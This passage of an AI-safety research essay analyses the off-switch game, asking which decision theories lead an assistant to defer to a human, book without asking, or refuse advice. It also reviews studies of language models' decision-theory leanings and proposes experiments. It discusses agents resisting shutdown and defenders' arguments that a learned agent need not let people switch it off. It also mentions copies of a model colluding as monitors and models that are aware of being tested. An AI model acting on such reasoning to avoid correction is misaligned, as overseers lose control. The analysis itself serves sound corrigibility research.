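Defenders of assistance games reply that an agent that has learned what people want should not always let them switch it off, just as good parents do not do everything an angry toddler demands. An agent with a long future would also have good reason to learn carefully before doing anything drastic, since even a small chance of avoiding a terrible mistake would be worth a long delay. We object to machines that pursue a fixed goal because we expect to specify the goal wrongly, and an agent that has spent a long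 time learning what we want should get it right. On this view, the agent can harmlessly stop deferring as long as it began with a correct account of how people's behaviour relates to their preferences and considered a wide enough range of goals.

A post on the Alignment Forum also argues that fully updated deference is not a strong argument against the approach, though it allows that the approach may have other problems that no one can solve. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano explains why many researchers remain unconvinced. Uncertainty about the goal is not enough to make an agent accept correction once it has considered all the evidence, so designers still need a method of learning values that eventually reaches the right answer. Many researchers expect to get that method wrong, and they want machines to accept correction so that such an error would not be fatal.

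The defenders' reply seems right about an agent with a correct model, but it doesn't help with Carey's faulty robot. That robot could learn everything about the human's preferences and still choose the risky plan, because the error is in how it turns those preferences into a goal.

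## Recalculate the value of deferring for each decision theory

Rob's decision theory has made no difference in the off-switch game so far because we assumed that Rob maximises expected utility, trusts its own updating and gets no evidence about Alice from its own actions. We now drop those assumptions to see which agents still defer.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison. Agrawal and colleagues list the main extensions of the game, such as costly messages, hidden information and sequences of decisions, but none of them compares decision theories. Neth discusses the matter only in a footnote. The verdicts below therefore come from applying each theory's definition to the game, except where a named author derived them.

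### A binding answer from someone who is always right

Suppose that booking the hotel would be worth either 10 or −10 to Alice, and that she approves it exactly when she would like it.

| | Alice would like the hotel | Alice would dislike the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 10 | 0 |

In each column, deferring does as well as the better of the other two acts. A causal agent uses the same credence p that Alice would like the hotel for all three acts, so it values deferring at 10p, booking at 20p − 10 and doing nothing at 0. The value of deferring, measured against the better of the other two acts, is the smaller of 10p and 10(1 − p), which is never negative.

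A ratificationist considers an act ratifiable if it is at least as good as the alternatives by the credences the agent would have if it had chosen that act. Deferring is always ratifiable because it is at least as good as the alternatives by any credences. Booking is ratifiable only if Rob would be certain, supposing that it books, that Alice would like the hotel. Deferring is therefore normally the only ratifiable act, so unlike with free looks, we don't need to know how the agent chooses between several.

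A risk-averse agent also defers, because deferring replaces every loss from booking with zero and keeps the gains, which cannot lower a risk-weighted score. If the hotel's utility is equally likely to lie anywhere from −40 to 60, booking scores −6.7 for an agent that squares probabilities, so it would rather do nothing than book, but deferring scores 7.2. If the range is −10 to 90, booking scores 23.3 and deferring scores 24.3. So deferring is worth about 1 to a confident Rob that is risk-averse, almost twice the 0.5 it is worth to one that maximises expected utility.

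An agent without exact credences might put the probability that Alice would like the hotel anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. Booking is worth between −4 and 8, and deferring between 3 and 9. Under the cautious rule, the agent defers because deferring has the best worst case. The permissive rule may allow an agent to refuse free evidence, but it requires deferring here because deferring is better than both alternatives under every probability in the set.

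These agents refused free evidence because of how they would respond to it. If Alice's answer is binding, they don't choose a response. Her answer commits Rob to the rule "book if she approves and otherwise don't", and if Alice is always right, that is the best rule that Ahmed and Salow's Conditionality would let him choose. Because the answer is binding, an agent that doubts its own updating can also defer without worrying about how it will interpret her answer.

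These calculations assume, however, that asking Alice does not change how much she would like the hotel. Neth notes that a proposal might change her preferences but sets this complication aside. If the booking were a birthday surprise, for example, asking would spoil it, and any of these agents could have good reason to book without asking.

### When booking is good news

An evidential agent may refuse to defer even to someone who is always right. Suppose Rob's credence that Alice would like the hotel is 0.9 if it books without asking and 0.5 if it defers. Booking is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. The value of deferring is 5 − 8 = −3, so an evidential Rob books, even though it knows that Alice makes no mistakes and that deferring does at least as well whether or not she would like the hotel. The case resembles Newcomb's problem, with booking corresponding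 to taking one box.

If Rob uses causal decision theory and has the same conditional credences, it defers. If it thinks it is equally likely to book or defer, its credence that Alice would like the hotel is 0.7, so deferring is worth 7 and booking is worth 4. If it is almost sure that it will book, its credence is close to 0.9, but deferring is still worth more than booking, at nearly 9 compared with nearly 8.

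The same figures show that booking is not ratifiable. If Rob supposes that it will book, it values booking at 8 and deferring at 9. Deferring is ratifiable, because if Rob supposes that it will defer, it values deferring at 5 and booking at 0. A ratificationist therefore defers.

We can work out how strong the correlation must be to stop an evidential agent from deferring. Let a be its credence that Alice would like the hotel if it books, and d the same credence if it defers. Let g be the average gain from a hotel she would like and l the average loss from one she would dislike. Booking is worth a × g − (1 − a) × l and deferring is worth d × g, so the agent books if

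a > (l + d × g)/(g + l)

| | d | g | l | Books if a is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel worth 10 or −10 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Unsure Rob | 0.6 | 30 | 20 | 0.76 |
| Confident Rob | 0.9 | 45 | 5 | 0.91 |

For the unsure Rob, booking must be strong evidence that Alice would like the hotel to outweigh the value of deferring. For the confident Rob, booking only has to raise the probability that she would like it by just over one percentage point, because deferring was worth only 0.5 to it in the first place. An error rate of 1.2 per cent was also enough to outweigh that value.

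The correlation can also favour deferring. If booking without asking were a sign of carelessness and lowered Rob's credence that Alice would like the hotel to 0.3, booking would be worth −4, so an evidential Rob would ask.

### Where the correlation could come from

Training could produce such a correlation if it affected both how good an assistant's proposals are and whether the assistant asks. Some training runs might produce assistants whose proposals are right 90 per cent of the time, and others might produce assistants that are right half the time. Training penalises unapproved bookings that turn out badly, so the good assistants learn to book at once and the poor ones learn to ask. Rob doesn't know which kind it is. Booking at once would be evidence that it is a good assistant, although it would not improve Rob's training.

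The tickle defence works well here if Rob knows its own record. If Rob knows it is right 90 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 9 and booking is worth 8. If it knows it is right half the time, deferring is worth 5 and booking is worth 0. Rob defers in both cases, because it learns nothing more about its training from its choice.

But an evidential Rob that hasn't seen its record may prefer not to check it, because it can foresee that it will defer afterward. If deferring is just as strong a sign of poor training among assistants that check their records, checking is worth 5, while booking without checking is worth 8. Designers can avoid this problem by giving the assistant its record instead of letting it choose whether to look.

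Other people's forecasts are harder to deal with. Suppose that on days when Alice expects Rob to book without asking, she first removes the hotels she would dislike from the list. Booking without asking is then evidence that she has checked the list. Rob can't remove this correlation just by knowing its own inclinations. It also has to know what she based her forecast on, so the correlation remains if she used logs that Rob can't see.

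If Alice made her forecast by working out what Rob's decision procedure would choose, a functional Rob books, because it treats the forecast as depending on that procedure. It does not treat the quality of its training as depending on its choice, so it defers in the other case.

If Alice checks the list less carefully tomorrow because Rob asked today, the connection is causal. A causal agent would count that loss too, and might protect future bookings by no longer asking.

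I think strong correlations of this kind are unlikely in ordinary use, because an assistant usually has direct evidence about a proposal, such as the price and the reviews, and its own decision to book adds little further evidence. But a confident evidential agent needs only a slight correlation, which designers would find hard to rule out.

### Managing the news about a shutdown button

In the closest earlier work on this difference, Soares and colleagues tried to design an agent that would pursue one goal if its programmers pressed a shutdown button and another if they didn't, with no reason to influence which happened. One approach adds a compensating term to the agent's utility, equal to what it would have expected to achieve in the other case. If that expectation is conditional on the button being pressed, the agent has a reason to "manage the news" by choosing acts that would make a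 press good news about the world.

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes a similarity to the dispute between causal and evidential decision theories. It proposes that the agent work out what would happen if something from outside set the shutdown button's position, ignoring whatever would normally lead people to press it. The agent then acts as if nothing could cause a press. The post acknowledges that this probably brings the usual problems causal decision theory has in cases like Newcomb's.

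The remedy would also remove the reason for deferring in the off-switch game, because Rob would learn nothing about Alice's wishes from a refusal if he treated it as imposed by an outside force. A causal agent in that game, by contrast, ignores what its own acts indicate but still treats Alice's answer as an effect of her wishes.

### An answer the agent may ignore

If Alice is always right and Rob is sure to update correctly, Rob will follow her advice anyway, so the conclusions so far also hold for advice. They can change if her answer leaves some doubt.

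A causal agent may refuse advice if asking for it is a symptomatic act. Suppose a booking site predicts whether Rob will consult Alice, and is right 90 per cent of the time. It shows Rob a hotel Alice would like if it predicts that Rob will ask, and one she would dislike if it doesn't. As in Finkelstein's bet, the payoff is a gain of 1 or a loss of 2. Rob thinks it is equally likely to ask or not, and Alice gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time.

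If Rob asks, its credence that she would like the hotel rises to 0.9. A refusal would lower it only to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, which is still above the two-thirds needed to make booking worthwhile, so Rob will book whatever she says. At Rob's present credence of 0.5, asking and then booking is worth −0.5, so a causal Rob does nothing instead.

If her answer is binding, a Rob that uses causal decision theory values asking at 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.2, and it defers.

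| | Causal Rob | Evidential Rob |
|---|---|---|
| Value of asking if the answer is advisory | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Value of asking if the answer is binding | 0.2 | 0.68 |

Here, a causal Rob accepts Alice's answer only if it is binding, because it wants to prevent the booking it would otherwise make after asking. This reverses the earlier case, where asking was not itself evidence about the hotel and the confident Rob was willing to hear Alice but not to be bound by her. A ratificationist may ask for the advice or do without it, just as it may look in Finkelstein's white box or not.

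An evidential agent may refuse advice if someone has predicted what it will do afterwards. Suppose Rob can add late checkout, worth 1 to Alice, to a booking. The hotel has forecast, with 99 per cent accuracy, whether the final booking will include late checkout. If it forecast that the booking would not, it reserved a suite for Alice, worth 1,000 to her. Alice knows whether she has the suite, and Rob can ask her.

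If Rob asks Alice, it will add late checkout whatever she answers, since that makes the booking better by 1 either way. An evidential Rob therefore values asking at 0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1 = 11. If it doesn't ask, it leaves out late checkout and expects 990, so Alice's information is worth 11 − 990 = −979 to it. A causal Rob adds late checkout whether or not it asks, so it values her information at zero.

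Making Alice's decision binding would not help an evidential Rob if she too would add late checkout. But if she would leave it out, deferring to her would be worth 990. Her binding answer would then have the same effect as a machine that fixes Rob's choice in advance.

Sometimes the human's message comes before the agent decides. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes an agent considering shutdown unprompted from one whose operators have asked it to shut down. A request should raise the agent's credence in rare, catastrophic outcomes, so an agent that would otherwise prefer to keep running may change its mind.

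For example, suppose continuing is worth 10 unless it leads to a catastrophe worth −1,000, which the agent thinks has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The expected value of continuing is about 9. If people are 50 times as likely to request a shutdown when a catastrophe is coming, a request raises the chance of catastrophe to nearly 5 per cent and lowers the expected value of continuing to about −38. Causal and evidential agents update on the request in the same way, so they can disagree only if complying would itself be evidence about the danger.

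### When the human can be wrong

If Alice may approve a hotel she would dislike or refuse one she would like, deferring is worse than not deferring in some states. She could make either mistake while choosing rationally if, like the user in Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, she lacks relevant information.

Suppose Alice's answer is binding but wrong 30 per cent of the time, and Rob is unsure, with a range of −40 to 60.

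| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | −6.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 10.2 | −1.1 |

Rob narrowly prefers to defer if it maximises expected utility, but switches itself off if it squares probabilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot facing an unreliable human may switch itself off if it expects its act to do harm. A risk-averse robot may do so even when it expects the act to do good.

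If e is Alice's error rate, the risk-averse Rob's score for deferring is 7.2 − 30.4e + 9.33e². This falls below zero when e is about 26 per cent, and Rob then switches off. The Rob that maximises expected utility defers until e reaches 31 per cent, then books without asking. Switching off is the safer failure if doing nothing is harmless, but it makes the assistant useless for this task.

When Rob is confident, it tolerates more errors from Alice if it is risk-averse. With a range of −10 to 90, the risk-averse Rob defers until Alice's error rate reaches about 2 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for a Rob that maximises expected utility. Above that rate, the risk-averse Rob still books, because booking scores well above zero.

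Human error also matters for the ratificationist if Rob's booking is evidence that Alice likes the hotel. In the earlier example, the hotel is worth 10 or −10, and Rob's credence that Alice likes it is 0.9 if Rob books and 0.5 if Rob defers. Let e be Alice's error rate. Supposing that Rob books, booking is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9 − 10e. Supposing that Rob defers, booking is worth 0 and deferring is worth 5 − 10e. Both acts are therefore ratifiable when Alice's error rate is between 10 and 50 per cent, and the ratificationist's choice in that range depends on its rule for choosing between ratifiable acts.

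A causal Rob's choice depends on what it predicts it will do. Deferring is worth 10(p − e) and booking is worth 10(2p − 1), so Rob defers when e is at most 1 − p. The credence p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as Rob becomes surer that it will book. If Alice is wrong 20 per cent of the time, Rob books if it is more than 75 per cent sure that it will book, and defers if it is less sure. Two causal agents with the same opinions can therefore act differently, as in Finkelstein's experiment.

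Agents without exact credences also lose their guarantee. If p lies between 0.3 and 0.9 and Alice is wrong 20 per cent of the time, deferring is worth between 1 and 7. Rob still defers under the cautious rule, but the permissive rule also allows him to book, which is better whenever p is above 0.8. If Alice is wrong 35 per cent of the time, deferring is worth −0.5 in the worst case, so a cautious Rob does nothing.

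The human may also be unable to rank the options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers a person who has to choose between options she cannot compare. If she is asked twice, she may choose differently each time. The robot takes this for a mistake, so it has less reason to defer to her. The paper proposes letting people say that they cannot compare the options.

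Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, analyse a robot that measures outcomes on several scales at once and can rule out an act only if another is better in a suitably strong sense. They prove that the robot cannot rule out deferring if the human is rational. If she makes mistakes and the robot is certain what she wants, it always rules out deferring. If it is uncertain, the result depends on the case. These results are weaker than the theorem for a single scale, because a robot that cannot rule out deferring may still be free to choose another act.

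### Neth's argument from information aversion

Neth argues that uncertainty about human preferences does not guarantee deference, partly because Rob may prefer not to learn what Alice wants if it is risk-averse, lacks exact credences or doubts its own updating. In that case, the information she could provide gives Rob no reason to ask her.

The information argument depends on the version of the game. In another footnote, Neth explains that if Alice's answer takes effect automatically, Rob might refuse to defer because the answer could be misleading. If Rob makes its own choice after hearing her, it might refuse because the information has negative value. The argument therefore applies only when Alice's answer is advisory and, for some agents, only when the answer can also be wrong.

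If Alice is always right, the risk-averse agent wants her advice, because it can only remove losses. If she is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the unsure Rob will book after she approves, because booking then scores about 3.9, and will do nothing after she refuses. Following her advice then gives the agent the same chances as obeying a binding answer, so free advice and a binding answer both score −1.1, and it would rather have neither.

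A cautious agent without exact credences can decline to ask for advice that it knows to be no worse than a coin toss. Suppose booking the hotel is worth 10 if Alice would like it and −10 if she wouldn't. Rob has an exact credence of 0.9 that she would like it, but thinks her reliability could be anywhere from 50 to 100 per cent. If Rob asks and she approves, it would book. If she refuses, the probability that she would like the hotel could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, so booking is worth −10 in the worst case and Rob would do nothing. Rob would therefore follow her advice, which is worth 4 if she is only 50 per cent reliable. Booking without asking is worth 8, so Rob doesn't ask.

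Doubt about updating is different because it can make advice harmful even if Alice is always right. Suppose the confident Rob hears her correctly but has a small chance, ε, of doing the opposite of what she advises. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, the same formula as for a human who gives the wrong answer with probability ε. If ε is above 1.2 per cent, Rob books without asking. If her answer is binding, this error does no harm, and deferring is still worth 40.5.

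So this Rob has a reason to prefer being bound. The kind of lapse matters, though. If Rob's only fault were sometimes ignoring refusals, her advice would be worth 0.5 × (1 − ε), which is never negative.

Besides the possibility of malfunction, Neth gives another reason to expect AI agents to have doubts like these. Conditionalization is NP-hard, so no known method computes it quickly in every case, and even approximating it is NP-hard. Neth says AI agents will at best approximate it.

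In simulations, however, Benavoli and colleagues found that approximation changed a robot's decisions relatively little. They generated 1,000 random human goals, gave the robot 30 noisy preferences for each, and compared four ways of estimating the human's utility. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred. The other three methods represented uncertainty with varying accuracy but led to similar decisions. This suggests that approximate updating is much less of a problem than ignoring uncertainty, though the simulations don't show how a robot that accounted for its own errors would behave.

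One could obviously reply to the rest of Neth's argument that we should avoid building agents that are risk-averse or lack exact credences. Neth considers this reasonable, but points out that many people are sensitive to risk and may want assistants that share their attitude, so being unable to build such assistants would be a real drawback.

I think a better reply is to make Alice's answer binding. That removes the information argument as a separate objection and leaves the problem of misleading answers. Neth describes a dilemma for attempts to prove that AI agents will defer, because strong assumptions may not apply to real agents and weak ones prove little. With a binding answer, we need to assume very little about the agent's attitude to risk or how it updates, but we have to assume that the human is always right.

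The reply also works only if the agent cannot get the same information elsewhere, such as from Alice's old reviews. *The Veto Variable* (2026) draws on Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to argue that deference is therefore "hostage to the information architecture". A Rob that maximises expected utility and trusts itself has more reason to use another source and decide for itself than a causal Rob that wants its later choice taken away, or a Rob that distrusts its own updating.

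Here are the verdicts for each theory. In the last two columns, deferring and listening also depend on how often the human is wrong.

| Agent | Binding answer, human always right | Binding answer, human sometimes wrong | Advisory answer, human sometimes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Defers, because deferring pays at least as well in every state | Defers if errors are rare enough; if booking is good news, its forecast of itself also matters | Listens, unless asking is a symptom that would lead it to a choice it now rejects |
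| Evidential | Defers, unless booking without asking is good enough news | Defers less readily, because errors reduce the value of deferring and the good news remains | Listens, unless asking or its later choice is bad news |
| Ratificationist | Defers, because booking normally fails the test | May be free to book or defer if booking is good news | May always listen if its later choice is no evidence, but may also be free to refuse |
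| Risk-averse | Defers, because the answer only removes losses | May switch itself off, because a wrong approval counts for more than a right one | May refuse to listen, because it would act on advice it now thinks too risky |
| Cautious, without exact credences | Defers, because deferring has the best worst case | May book or switch itself off, if that has a better worst case | May refuse to listen, because a refusal could make it give up a good booking |
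| Permissive, without exact credences | Defers, if its probabilities all leave room for doubt | May be free to book or defer, because its probabilities disagree | May listen or refuse, because it can't predict its later choice |
| Doubts its own updating | Defers, because it has nothing to decide afterwards | Defers as readily as an agent without doubts | May refuse to listen, because it might misuse the answer |

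## Find out which decision theory a trained system follows

The verdicts for Rob apply to a real assistant only if the assistant's choices fit one of the theories. Neth grants for the sake of argument that we can model AI agents as following decision rules, but warns that nothing in the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. Developers train the network by adjusting it until its outputs score well, so if its choices fit a theory, they do so because of training.

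### What reward teaches an agent that others can predict

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn high rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that estimate what each action earns and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. The rewards can depend on the agent's policy (its probability of choosing each action) as well as on the action it takes.

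In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5. The opaque box holds 10 with probability x, where x is the agent's own probability of taking one box. Taking one box therefore earns 10x on average, and taking both earns 10x + 5. Whatever its current policy, the agent earns 5 more on average when it takes both boxes, so it learns to take both every time. It then earns 5 a round, although an agent that always took one box would earn 10.

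Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent keeps exploring and its policy settles, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning its actions are the best ones given that policy. But the policy may never settle. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and an agent that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value can't settle on that. An agent that stops exploring may keep taking one box because it never finds out what taking both would have paid.

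The same reasoning applies to Rob. The hotel is again worth 10 or −10, and the answer is binding and always right. Suppose that the more often Rob books without asking, the more often Alice removes bad hotels from the list beforehand. If Rob books without asking with probability x, the chance that she would like the hotel is 0.5 + 0.4x. Booking then earns 8x on average and deferring earns 5 + 4x. Deferring earns more for every x, so training pushes Rob towards always deferring, which earns 5, even though always booking would earn 8.

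If Alice can instead forecast what Rob will do on a particular day, the earlier case applies, and she would like 90 per cent of the hotels Rob books and 50 per cent of those it asks about. Booking then earns 8 and deferring 5, so the same learning method teaches Rob to book. Rob's behaviour fits causal decision theory if people forecast its general habits, and evidential decision theory if they forecast each choice. Bell and colleagues think forecasts of habits are more realistic for AI, because others can work out a program's probabilities from its source code even if it randomises its choices.

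Later work has tried to change what the agent learns. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result on ratifiable policies as a reason to evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. It implements an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems that plans for the worst case, meaning the lowest expected reward among the possibilities it considers.

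*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports a similar effect in the language model Kimi K2.6, which the researchers trained on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. In the basic version, each copy gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The model gave 16 responses to each prompt, and the researchers graded each response by its average score against the other 15. Training then reinforced responses with above-average grades.

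If eight of the 16 responses cooperate, each cooperating response earns about −0.07 on average and each defecting response about 1.07, so training reinforces defection. Each response would earn 1 if the whole group cooperated and 0 if the whole group defected, but this method only compares responses within a group.

After 70 training steps, the model was 3.4 times more likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory than it was before training. On 130 questions about its attitudes, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and two moved the other way. Training the model on choices therefore changed the views it expressed. However, the researchers designed the experiment to make this effect easy to detect. They expect the pressure in ordinary training to be weaker and noisier, and think developers may be able to override it easily.

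### When an overseer assigns the reward

A person or another program often decides a trained system's reward. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that tries to maximise its score from an overseer, who scores each act by how much good she expects it to have done. The agent uses a decision theory to pursue a high score, and the overseer uses one to calculate that score. Which of the two determines the agent's behaviour depends on what the overseer can see.

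In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent made, the score depends only on that amount, so the agent's own decision theory determines how many boxes it takes.

If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, she has to estimate how much money it got. An overseer who uses evidential probabilities gives a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Even a causal agent will then take one box, because doing so causes it to get a higher score. An overseer who uses causal probabilities scores taking both boxes 1,000 higher than taking one, so even an evidential agent takes both.

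Once the agent has taken one box, even a causal overseer should expect that it got the million. If she scores the agent by her honest estimate of the result, she rewards a choice she considers irrational. To make the agent choose as she would, she has to give a score she knows is less accurate.

The same problem could affect ratings of Rob. In the case where Alice forecasts each choice, a rater who sees only whether Rob asked, and who scores each act by its average result, scores booking higher than deferring. Rob then has a reason to book, whichever decision theory it follows. A rater who used the same probability for both acts would score deferring higher.

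Oesterheld assumes that the agent already understands how the overseer scores it, and leaves open which theory describes existing learning algorithms. More recently, Alex Mallen argues that reward-seeking systems will probably follow causal decision theory, because many algorithms select actions that cause high reward. The Kimi experiment supports this for one kind of training, but Bell and colleagues' example shows that the result also depends on what others can predict.

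### What language models answer

By August 2026, the best language models could almost always work out what each decision theory recommends. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of such questions right. The questions come from DTBench, a dataset that Oesterheld and colleagues first published in 2024. According to Epoch AI, it now has 407 questions that test skill and 130 that test attitudes, and random guessing scores 40 per cent on the skill questions.

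Skill questions, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given situation, have correct answers. Attitude questions ask what the model itself favours, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and there is no agreed answer. A model could therefore get every skill question right and still follow neither theory.

In the 2024 study, more skilled models also tended to agree more with the evidential theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern among recent Anthropic models. Both skill and agreement with the evidential theory also increased when the models spent more effort on a question. Anthropic measures this partly because models that favour the evidential theory may cooperate better with their own copies, which could make it riskier to use them to monitor each other.

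But Anthropic suggests that the trend may really be towards functional rather than evidential decision theory. It examined 102 responses in which Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90, the model concluded that the functional and evidential theories agreed, and it always followed them. In the other 12, it concluded that the functional theory agreed with the causal one, and it followed the functional theory in 10. Anthropic had no expert answers for what functional decision theory recommends, so these counts rely on the model's own reasoning.

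Results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, fit this explanation less well. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a member of the DTBench team counted 17 questions on which the model did not fully choose the evidential answer. On 13 of them, functional and evidential decision theory give the same answer, so the model departed from both.

An evidential Rob may book without asking in some cases where a functional Rob would defer. DTBench has few questions on which the two theories disagree, so we can't tell from a high "evidential" score whether Rob would book or defer in those cases.

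### Why answers are not enough

*Every Major LLM Is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026) describes an informal test of seven models, all of which said they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. When the tester reduced the $1 million prize to $1,001, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. An evidential agent should switch if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, because taking one box is then worth $991 by the evidential formula and taking both is worth $1,010. The post nevertheless treats switching as a sign that a model was not reasoning from principle. DeepSeek and Grok both calculated roughly those dollar values, but Grok still took one box, which didn't fit the theory that its calculation seemed to apply.

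In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an earlier informal test, jacktlab makes the related point that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual reasons. A model also gives up nothing by saying it would take one box.

Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers. After training, Kimi said in 18 of 20 trials that cooperating with a copy of oneself is irrational, up from none before. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it said no in all 20 trials, both before and after training. Answers to some attitude questions can also depend on things other than decision theory. One question asks whether an assistant must warn a programmer that an AI she is building will lean towards causal decision theory. Opus 4.7 said no in all four trials. This counts as a causal answer, but a model could also say no because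 it thinks the matter is too minor to mention.

Models may also recognise the problems. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, a blackmailer who can predict perfectly sends a company a letter asking for $100 million. A scandal would cost the company $150 million. The blackmailer sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the company will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't pay. Paying would therefore show that there is no scandal, but it wouldn't prevent one. Mythos 5 recommended refusing, as the causal and functional theories do. But it also identified the paper the problem came from, recalled the paper's answer and called it the expected one. Anthropic adds that such choices may partly reflect the model's awareness that it is being tested.

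### Measure what the system gives up

A better test would give the system a task in which its choices affect its score, and offer it free evidence or a free review. Each case should have two versions that differ only in whether the system's choice is evidence about the state. The earlier cases give the following predictions, with the causal figures assuming that the agent thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse:

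| Offer | No correlation: either agent | Correlation: causal agent | Correlation: evidential agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Alice about the suite before deciding on late checkout | 0 | 0 | −979 |
| Get advice that is right 80 per cent of the time about a hotel worth 1 or −2 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Accept a binding, always correct answer about a hotel worth 10 or −10 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

To create the correlation in the last case, the experimenter can first run the system once in private. If it books, the experimenter gives the hotel a 90 per cent chance of being good, and if it asks, a 50 per cent chance. The experimenter then runs the system again with the same inputs and random numbers, so that it makes the same choice, and counts the result of this second run. In the version without a correlation, the chance is 70 per cent whatever the system chose in the first run. In both versions, the instructions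 describe the procedure truthfully and don't mention the boxes and predictors of Newcomb's problem.

The experimenter can vary the fee for asking, or pay the system to ask, to find the amount at which it changes its choice. Without the correlation, evidential and causal agents should both pay up to 3 to have Alice decide. With the correlation, a causal agent should still pay to ask, but an evidential agent should ask only if it is paid at least 3. A system that simply dislikes asking would be reluctant in both versions, so we should compare the amounts at which it switches in each.

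The experimenter also needs to know whether the system believes its choice is correlated with the hotel's quality. In separate runs, the experimenter can have the system estimate how likely the hotel is to be good if the system books and if the system asks. If the two estimates are the same, the system has not taken the correlation into account, so an unchanged fee doesn't show that it follows causal decision theory.

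The system's forecast of its own behaviour also matters. In the advice case, a causal agent that is sure it will ask values asking at 0.7, as an evidential agent does, so that value doesn't distinguish the two. The binding answer avoids this problem, because a causal agent gives it a value between 1 and 5 whatever it expects to do.

Refusals in the version without a correlation would suggest a different cause. For example, an agent that squares probabilities would place no value on the 80 per cent advice, because it would score booking at −0.08 even after Alice approves.

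To tell evidential agents from functional ones, the experimenter needs a correlation that doesn't come from running the system's own decision procedure. One way is to train two versions of the system, one more inclined to book, and give that version the better hotels without telling either version which one it is. Booking is then evidence of a good hotel, so an evidential agent may book, but a functional agent has no reason to. The system must not be able to detect its own inclination before it chooses. If it could, booking would give it no further evidence about the hotel, and both kinds of agent would choose alike (the tickle defence).

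A trained system may fit one theory when the answer is advice and another when it is binding, or it may change its choice when the experimenter rewords the task. If so, developers should rely on the fees they measured in settings close to the system's intended use, rather than on a conclusion that the system follows any one theory.
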